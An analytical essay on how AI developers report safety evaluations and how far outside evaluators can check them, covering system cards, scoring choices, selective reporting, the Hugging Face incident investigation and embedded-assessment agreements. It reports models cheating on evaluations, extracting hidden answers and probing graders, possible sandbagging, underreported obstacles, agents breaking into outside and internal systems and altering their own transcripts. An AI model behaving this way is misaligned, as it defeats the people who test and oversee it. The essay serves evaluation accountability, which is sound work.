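People may also exploit the rule. A competitor, or a lawyer acting for clients, could commission an alarming study and keep its data secret. As such studies became more common, an unverified report would be less likely to be sound. Once that likelihood fell below about 24 percent, an unverified report would no longer justify acting in the example. A provisional restriction should expire on a fixed date unless the researchers have allowed a confidential check or other evidence has confirmed the harm. Otherwise the researchers could get a permanent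 ban by refusing to cooperate.

The manufacturer with the safety study can usually remove the disadvantage, because it owns the data and can agree to a confidential review. If the study passes, the estimated risk drops from 13 percent to 5 percent and the case for the restriction disappears. Researchers who report harm from patients' records may not have this option, because the records can belong to a hospital or a government that controls who sees them. A regulator that wants to check both kinds of evidence can make a review of the manufacturer's data a condition of approval, but may have to negotiate access to the patients' records.

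## What AI developers disclose about their safety evaluations

An AI developer that calls its new model safe enough to release is in much the same position as the manufacturer with the safety study. Much of the testing still takes place inside AI companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Companies' system cards are now long and often frank about bad results, but they give readers little material for checking a particular claim.

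### One claim about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a High or Critical threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Astra reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, OpenAI reported several tests, including one that used 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05 percent on this test, which OpenAI said was "below our indicative threshold for High capability".

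OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eleven weeks later, and this time the company judged that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the High threshold for self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that, before using Astra more widely in-house, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that can stop the models' tasks.

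Here is what the September card's passage on the debugging test tells a reader:

| Part of the evidence | What the passage gives |
|---|---|
| Model version | The name "Astra", without a checkpoint or a reasoning setting |
| Questions | Their number, their origin and how long they took people; none of the bugs |
| Harness | Nothing on tools, time limit or computing budget |
| Attempts | Nothing |
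| Transcripts | None |
| Grading | Nothing on who or what decided that Astra had solved a bug |
| Threshold | The word "indicative", but no number in the text |

General settings described elsewhere in the card may fill some of these gaps, but a reader would have to guess whether they applied to this test. The reader has to look for the threshold in the accompanying chart.

If Astra made one attempt at each of 41 bugs, its score must be a whole number of forty-firsts, and the published score fits 32/41, or 78.05 percent. OpenAI adds that the evaluation "includes 6 alignment auditing-related tasks", in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour that researchers had found in real experiments. The wording leaves unclear whether these six are among the 41 or additional to them. With 47 tasks, 36 successes would give 76.60 percent and 37 would give 78.72, neither of which matches the published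 score. The six are therefore probably among the 41, or else OpenAI left them out of the score. This arithmetic, the same as in GRIM, can't determine the number of attempts, because a model with four tries at each bug, and credit for any bug it solved at least once, could also end up with 32.

Chance also affects the result because the test has only 41 bugs. A model that solves 32 of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 63 to 88 percent. Astra would have missed an 80 percent threshold by one bug and a 95 percent threshold by seven. Without knowing the threshold, readers can't tell how far below it Astra scored.

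It is also unclear what counts as solving a bug. In September OpenAI said the test measured whether models can "find and resolve" bugs. In the November description, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model gets code and logs from failed experiments and has to identify the cause. Explaining why an experiment failed is often easier than repairing it. Either OpenAI changed the test or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

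OpenAI is more forthcoming about other tests in the same chapter. In PostTrainBench Lite, a model has to improve an existing open model through further training. The card gives the time limit (five hours), the hardware (one graphics chip), the three open models, the four target benchmarks, and the formula for the score:

score = (*S*<sub>trial</sub> − *S*<sub>base</sub>)/(*S*<sub>instruct</sub> − *S*<sub>base</sub>), limited to the range from 0 to 1

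*S*<sub>base</sub> is the open model's benchmark result before the extra training, *S*<sub>trial</sub> is its result afterwards, and *S*<sub>instruct</sub> is the result of a version that its makers trained to follow instructions. If the three results are 20, 55 and 70, the score is 35/50, or 0.7. The card also states that another AI model checks for cheating, such as training on the test answers, and scores any cheating as zero. An outsider could rebuild much of this test, partly because it uses public models and benchmarks. The debugging test uses OpenAI's private research, which explains why OpenAI did not publish the bugs but not why it left out the time limit.

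Anthropic states one of its thresholds for AI research as a number. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the company's pace of development, and that external testing supported this finding. Readers depend on Anthropic for the measurement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputes a similar judgement about Anthropic's November model, Claude Mythos 5.2. He cites an estimate by METR that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3. METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's judgement about the released one, and its range includes 2, so it gives little reason for confidence on either side. He also complains that in biology it is unclear what higher result would have crossed the threshold.

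### Why honest scores differ

The same test runs can produce more than one correct score. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-6 Astra ten long hacking scenarios, and OpenAI published the results in two forms. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27 percent. Astra's score was therefore one and a half times Sol's on the first measure and more than twice Sol's on the second. The first measure is more relevant to a defender worried about a patient attacker, and the second to someone who wants to know how reliable the model is.

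Safeguards score lower when a test counts repeated attempts. In one test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of the attacker's allotted attempts. A model that withstands 99 percent of independent attacks would withstand 100 in a row only about 37 percent of the time. For malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content, OpenAI instead reports the average share of attempts the model withstands, which rose to 99.79 percent for Astra. At that rate, an attacker with 300 independent attempts would have a 47 percent chance of getting through at least once.

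Readers can sometimes infer an undisclosed number of attempts from the published percentages. Infobae reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5 percent. If each model had the same number of attempts, the smallest number that fits all three percentages is 200, with 107, 101 and 63 successes. Larger numbers also fit, but 200 is a natural guess. With 200 independent attempts each, chance could easily explain the three-point gap between the two new models, but not their lead over the old one. The true uncertainty is greater, because repeated attempts on the same flaw are not independent.

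The choice of harness also affects a model's score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 puzzles with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 90 with one that also lets it keep notes during a long task. The score of 60 is the right one for comparing the model with others tested on the standard harness. If the test measured a dangerous skill, the score of 90 would be more relevant, because people who want to misuse a model will choose whatever harness works best.

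METR had trouble grading GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 when it measured the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would test the final one.

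| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model succeeds without cheating in 50 of 100 runs, fails in 30 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 62.5 percent if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Even modest differences like these can change the time horizon a lot if the cheating occurs mostly in long tasks, where the evaluator has the fewest other runs. When METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

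Each treatment can be defended. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might still be able to, and breaking into the grading system is itself a skill worth knowing about. METR, which needed OpenAI's approval to publish, considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would not have known how much it depended on the way METR counted cheating.

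A developer's score and an independent one can differ for several reasons at once, as in the best-known dispute of this kind. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that made the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. The released o3 was also a different version of the model. None of these explanations involves dishonesty, but the higher figure had been public for four months by then.

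Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. Because its graders, datasets and policies change, OpenAI advises against comparing most scores across cards.

Two evaluators may also disagree because they asked different questions. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own high-level biology tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra doing slightly worse than its predecessor, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, but different questions could explain the gap equally well. Readers of the card can't look for signs of deliberate underperformance because they don't have both sets of transcripts.

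### Selective reporting

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but a low score is more convenient for them on a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer can get one without falsifying anything, by using a weak harness, allowing few attempts or choosing which runs to report.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, and a score of 18 or more would trigger extra safeguards. The model has about a 27 percent chance of scoring below 18 in a single run. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 18 rises to 79 percent. A checker who read every transcript behind that score would find only genuine transcripts, and would need a list of every run to detect the problem.

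Outsiders can't count runs that a company never mentions, so there is no good measure of how common such omissions are. A published plan, dated before the test and stating the number of runs, would make them visible. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for links to such plans in a database covering 635 benchmarks and found none.

The choice of checkpoint can bias a result in either direction. Anthropic gave METR an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, as thezvi notes. Testing the stronger version is likely to overstate the risk from AI research ability, which is the safer mistake. Testing a weaker version would give false reassurance. If a developer doesn't name the version tested, readers cannot tell whether the score is biased upward or downward.

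In its August update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that it measures safety in areas such as disallowed content and mental health at the models' lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way. That is a sensible way to estimate typical behaviour, and OpenAI was right to disclose the setting. However, the scores don't describe how the models behave when users let them reason for longer.

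The best-documented kind of selective reporting concerns safeguards. A developer can test what a model knows before adding safeguards, or test whether the finished product refuses dangerous requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven systems and found both kinds of result for only one, OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had tested the capabilities of Claude 3 and 3.5 using versions that seldom refused, but had not published tests of the finished safeguards. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished product. Meta said it had detected no "meaningful uplift" to malicious users from Llama 3.1 but gave few details, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

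Bowen and colleagues tested four models themselves to show why both results matter. They measured knowledge with public multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
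| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous from the first column of results alone, and o1 and Gemini look equally safe from the second alone. However, o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini if its safeguards failed or someone stole the model. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the public questions as a substitute and call the exercise a proof of concept.

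The survey of company practice dates from July 2025, and the leading companies' cards have since improved on this point. OpenAI states that its jailbreak tests of Astra leave out the public product's additional safeguards, and it reports the model's refusals separately from its monitors' performance. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, and used a version with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

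Developers also publish unfavourable results. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in its comparison. OpenAI disclosed in November that its new models more often left out obstacles when reporting on their own work, and that early tests had shown weaker resistance to jailbreaks. When OpenAI discovered that it had misconfigured its health tests of Astra, it corrected the scores and recorded the change in the card's log. These disclosures are evidence that the companies are not intent on hiding bad news. But the companies chose which results to produce and publish, and the disclosures don't show what share of the unfavourable results they represent.

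### Reporting checklists

A checklist makes omissions easier to notice than prose does, because each one leaves a blank field. Evaluation Cards, a system built by Reuel and colleagues, automatically collects published results and shows readers what is missing. Its full list has 28 fields, including a test's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. A much shorter list covers the minimum needed to rerun a test, which is the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, the shorter list also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. OpenAI's passage on the debugging test gives none of these five items.

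Few published results do much better:

| What is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Results with every field needed for a rerun | 3.5% |
| Agent results that state the plan and limits | 0% |
| Fields filled in for the median benchmark, full list | 10.7% |
| Basic rerun fields filled in by developers, where an outsider also reported | 0.0% |
| The same fields filled in by the outsiders | 16.6% |

The last two rows come from 180 cases in which a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark. Outsiders disclosed little, and developers disclosed nothing on these fields. The database takes its results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, so a setting that appears only in the text of a system card may count as missing. It also covers mostly general benchmarks, and in-house tests like OpenAI's 41 bugs may be better or worse documented. (Reuel and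 colleagues have a small reporting problem of their own. Their abstract mentions 101,843 results and 10 interviews, the body of the paper 101,955 and 12.)

For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there is usually no second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, about half of the 181 groups contained scores that differed by more than the 5 percent cut-off used by Reuel and colleagues. A difference that large isn't proof of an error, because the cut-off doesn't account for chance. Two honest runs of a 100-task test on a model with a 20 percent success rate would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time.

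Other checklists cover some of the same topics. Model Cards, which developers have used since 2019, describe a model's intended uses and its performance in different conditions. Audit Cards focus on the evaluators, including their independence and access to the model. STREAM is for reports on chemical and biological tests, where missing details matter most. According to Reuel and colleagues' comparison, each provides part of a reporting framework, but none specifies a format for the records of individual runs. Bowen and colleagues ask for less and focus directly on safety decisions. They say companies should, at a minimum, disclose whether a model exceeded a danger threshold fixed in advance and report results before and after safeguards, including how well the safeguards withstood attacks.

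Long forms have a poor record, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. Filling them in duplicates work that developers have already done for their own cards, and few people keep doing it. Automatic collection avoids that work but can't collect what nobody has published. Evaluation Cards also has no grades or pass mark, so if a developer leaves every field blank, the only consequence is that the blanks are displayed. Even a complete form can describe a bad test. For the debugging claim, seven short answers, one for each row of the first table, would be more useful than 28 fields.

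### Why developers don't publish more

OpenAI withholds some information to protect people. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI did not disclose the product names, the configurations or how the exploits worked, because the software's makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. It also keeps secret the three detailed scenarios of biological attack that it uses to test its safeguards. The card's account of those safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which contains information that could help attackers.

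Developers also withhold data to protect commercial secrets. The 41 bugs come from unpublished research, and a rival could learn from them what OpenAI is working on. METR, which depends on developers for access, considers it reasonable for them to share technical details with evaluators in confidence and to check reports for accidental leaks.

Publishing transcripts could also spoil later tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Published transcripts, like test questions, could end up in training data and make both problems worse, so a developer might withhold them until it retires the test.

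None of these reasons applies to the number of attempts, the time limit, the pass rule or the threshold in the debugging test. If Astra had one attempt and eight hours per bug, for example, a rival would learn very little from knowing that. OpenAI's best argument for keeping the threshold vague is that the decision rests on several tests and on experience of using the model, so outsiders would read too much into one number. That is a good reason to call the threshold indicative and explain what could override it, but OpenAI could still publish the number with that explanation.

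The bugs and transcripts are harder to publish but could go to a reviewer who agrees to keep them confidential. OpenAI has shown its secret biological scenarios to selected third parties for feedback. A reviewer bound by similar terms could regrade the 41 debugging runs, check whether there were any others, and report whether the count of 32 was right.

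## Outside evaluators' access to AI developers and control over their reports

How much the public would learn from a confidential regrading of OpenAI's 41 debugging runs depends on the terms OpenAI sets. Such terms can differ in whether they let an outside evaluator set the scope of the work, see the evidence, reach its own conclusions, and publish them.

If OpenAI asks a reviewer only whether its graders marked the 41 runs correctly, the reviewer can't ask whether OpenAI ran the test five times and reported the lowest score. A broader question doesn't help if OpenAI provides the 41 transcripts but no list of other runs. A reviewer who gets the list and finds four higher scores must still be free to call the published score misleading, and to publish that finding so that people outside OpenAI can learn of it.

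OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". A private report can provide that protection, but it gives nobody outside the company a reason to believe the system card.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for what an evaluator can see.

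| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts to the model and read its answers, as a customer does |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word |
| White-box | Examine everything inside the model, including its weights, and retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, training data and internal test results, and question staff |

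Black-box access is enough for a replication, but it doesn't show the evaluator how the developer got its own score. White-box access allows more demanding tests. For example, an evaluator could retrain a model to stop refusing requests, to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Source verification requires outside-the-box access, because the transcripts, logs and discarded runs are in the developer's files. An evaluator can have this access without access to the model, as was roughly the case in the best-documented outside investigation of an AI company so far.

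### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three people from outside safety non-profits investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

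OpenAI set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and covered seven questions, including which models took part, whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which the three researchers did not see before publication. Checking its claims was outside their scope.

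The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 to 31 July. The researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Such a search can miss an agent that helped in some other way. In their first report, the researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August.

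On the third visit, the researchers received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the agents' main message board. Some of these overlapped with the transcripts they already had, and the combined total was about 1,300. If the researchers had stopped after the planned two days, they would have based their report on less than a quarter of that total.

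They also tested whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one, much as a GAO auditor traces documents forward to a database. They concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the set contained only a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

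About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to research after the incident. The researchers could read what these agents had done, but could not test how the model would act in the same situation with different instructions. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had. However, the agents themselves had altered parts of some transcripts, and the researchers could not rule out tampering they had missed.

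The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many contained millions of tokens. If the average was two million, someone who read 120,000 words a day would need more than 40 years to finish. The researchers therefore delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The copies reading the transcripts made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. The researchers found no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the models, worth about $400,000.

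### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the outset that Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from the report. Their private report to the company contained more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to quote thirty in the public report. They paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. According to a note in the report, OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

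On the first page, the researchers state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the gap, they could not have made that statement, and its absence would have warned readers.

A right to give this kind of warning can be very valuable. Suppose developers remove something important from 20 of every 100 such reports. If evaluators aren't allowed to mention it, readers have to assume that any given report has a 20 percent chance of an important gap. If evaluators are allowed to mention it and do so in 18 of the 20 cases, only two of the 82 reports without a warning have an important gap, or about 2 percent. Readers can't see the missing text, so they still depend on the evaluators' judgement of what is important.

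OpenAI also commented on parts of the draft that it had no right to redact, and the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their work might encourage developers "not to bring external researchers in to investigate serious incidents". This also affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

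### Was it independent?

Critics of the investigation say no other industry would call it independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, could cut the text and had no obligation to invite the same people back after the next incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that the visits were short and the analysis relied on AI agents. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI.) The article quoted Greenblatt's own complaint that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

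Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive conclusions. They say that nobody could have done a similar investigation without AI agents in the time available, and that OpenAI was very forthcoming. Nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth during a busy period. The company twice raised the limit on how fast the team could process text, to ten times the original, and supplied more data when asked. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

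The footnote is a good reason to read some parts of the report more sceptically than others. A wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI could easily have affected how alarming the report sounds or how warmly it thanks OpenAI, but it is unlikely to have changed the number of agents in the attack, which the researchers worked out from over a thousand transcripts. The admission also counts in the researchers' favour, since few auditors tell readers how their commercial or professional interests influenced a draft.

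The narrow scope seems a more serious weakness than the editing. Even fully honest answers to the researchers' seven questions couldn't show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate.

### METR's other reviews

METR has worked with OpenAI under several other arrangements. Its post on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI approved the passages about how often the model cheated, but readers are still worse off when a company can block a report than when it can only redact it. A redacted report can carry a warning, while a blocked one may leave no public trace, in which case readers can't tell whether the published reports are typical.

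METR had a smaller role with gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. OpenAI had trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. METR reviewed the methods but did not rerun the tests. A reviewer can notice this way that a harness is too weak or that the developer left out an obvious comparison, but can't tell whether somebody miscopied a score without producing another score to compare it with.

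METR and Redwood got much deeper access in the summer of 2026, when each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, where they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the computers they used never left the premises.

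The evaluators had correspondingly little power to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Keeping unfixed flaws private doesn't justify hiding that a redaction was made, since disclosing this would help no attacker. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They expected more transparency in future evaluations.

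### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside the company with an employee's access to internal material. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to thezvi. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

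Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but it needs a fixed deadline so that the company can't delay a report indefinitely.

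Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions the same month, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. They asked for independent control over findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. This protection matters because a company can punish an evaluator without breaking any agreement, by inviting someone else next time.

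In the talks that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to an October Reuters report citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators.

The companies worried that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since someone who had spent a few months inside a leading AI company would be a valuable recruit for a competitor. But another of Reuters' sources said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For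 instance, the size of a training run could help a rival plan its own and help an evaluator estimate how much more capable the next model will be, so no general rule about trade secrets can settle whether an evaluator may publish it.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate.

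Under Anthropic's distinction, a new firm that needs approval for its first reports and hopes to get more freedom later has a reason to make those reports agreeable to the company. The public also has no record of the firm's earlier work there to help it judge those first reports.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty would see or how it would report. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, Faculty's reports will need Anthropic's approval.

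### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a lab that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and thezvi describe what each assessor will do.

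| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | One training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
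| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The four have quite different powers. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can examine code, training data and records of the models' reasoning, and query unfinished versions of models. Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than auditing. It may well make the models safer, but it will do less to help outsiders check OpenAI's claims.

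Limiting which periods an evaluator can examine matters a lot when the claim under test is that something never happened. One of Apollo's tasks is to assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose they did so in only one week out of 26, and the agreed period covers four of the 26. If nobody knew which week it was when the period was agreed, Apollo would have about a 15 percent chance of examining it. A clean result would be good evidence about the four weeks examined but weak evidence about the other 22.

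### Redaction and attestation

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It may also ask Apollo to redact its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material or request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but that promise is hard to enforce because an unfavourable document usually also contains something confidential. Apollo still has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to list the questions it was unable to assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

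Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access. In return, Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. The right to report refusals is useful because refusing an assessor who is bound to secrecy is more telling than refusing the public.

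The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to accept. One such model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and if Transluce had been studying it under the current terms, it could not have published what it found. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them and is meant to be independent of the company's managers, but people outside OpenAI would still have to trust it to act.

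Apollo can't publish a factual claim based only on a conversation with OpenAI staff. If an employee tells an Apollo researcher that a team skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo must first either establish this in another way, such as from the team's logs, or ask OpenAI to attest to it (formally confirm it). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

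A fair reason for requiring attestation is that employees get things wrong, and a company shouldn't have to answer publicly for every casual guess they make. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that someone has mentioned the matter, and with a short list of permitted contacts, it may be able to work out who. An employee who realises this may decide to say nothing.

OpenAI draws up that list, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suppose five of 200 employees know about a problem and the list has 20 names. If OpenAI picked the names at random, there would be about a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five was on the list. If one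 of the five chose the names and wanted to hide the problem, that person would leave all five off. Letting the assessor choose half the names from a staff directory would be a simple improvement.

### Do the agreements meet the pledge?

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and he called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain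 for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. The three may well resent being fired, but they also saw some of these negotiations from inside the company.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

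Transluce's announcement is better evidence than either side's comments, because Transluce has read its agreement and has no obvious reason to understate its access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR said in that proposal that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The first phase therefore does not meet the pledge, although later phases might.

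Some limits on assessors' access are defensible. Employees use Slack to discuss illnesses, pay and quarrels with colleagues as well as safety, and few would want an outsider to read all of it. An assessor could instead supply search terms and have a lawyer acceptable to both sides remove the personal messages. Privacy concerns do not justify OpenAI confining METR to a single training run.

According to thezvi, people should welcome the agreements but also say plainly that they fall short. He points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

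On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, thought the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. These may be the same limits Apollo announced in November. If Apollo cannot reach a finding, its right to explain why will be more useful to readers than a confident verdict based on a few agreed weeks.

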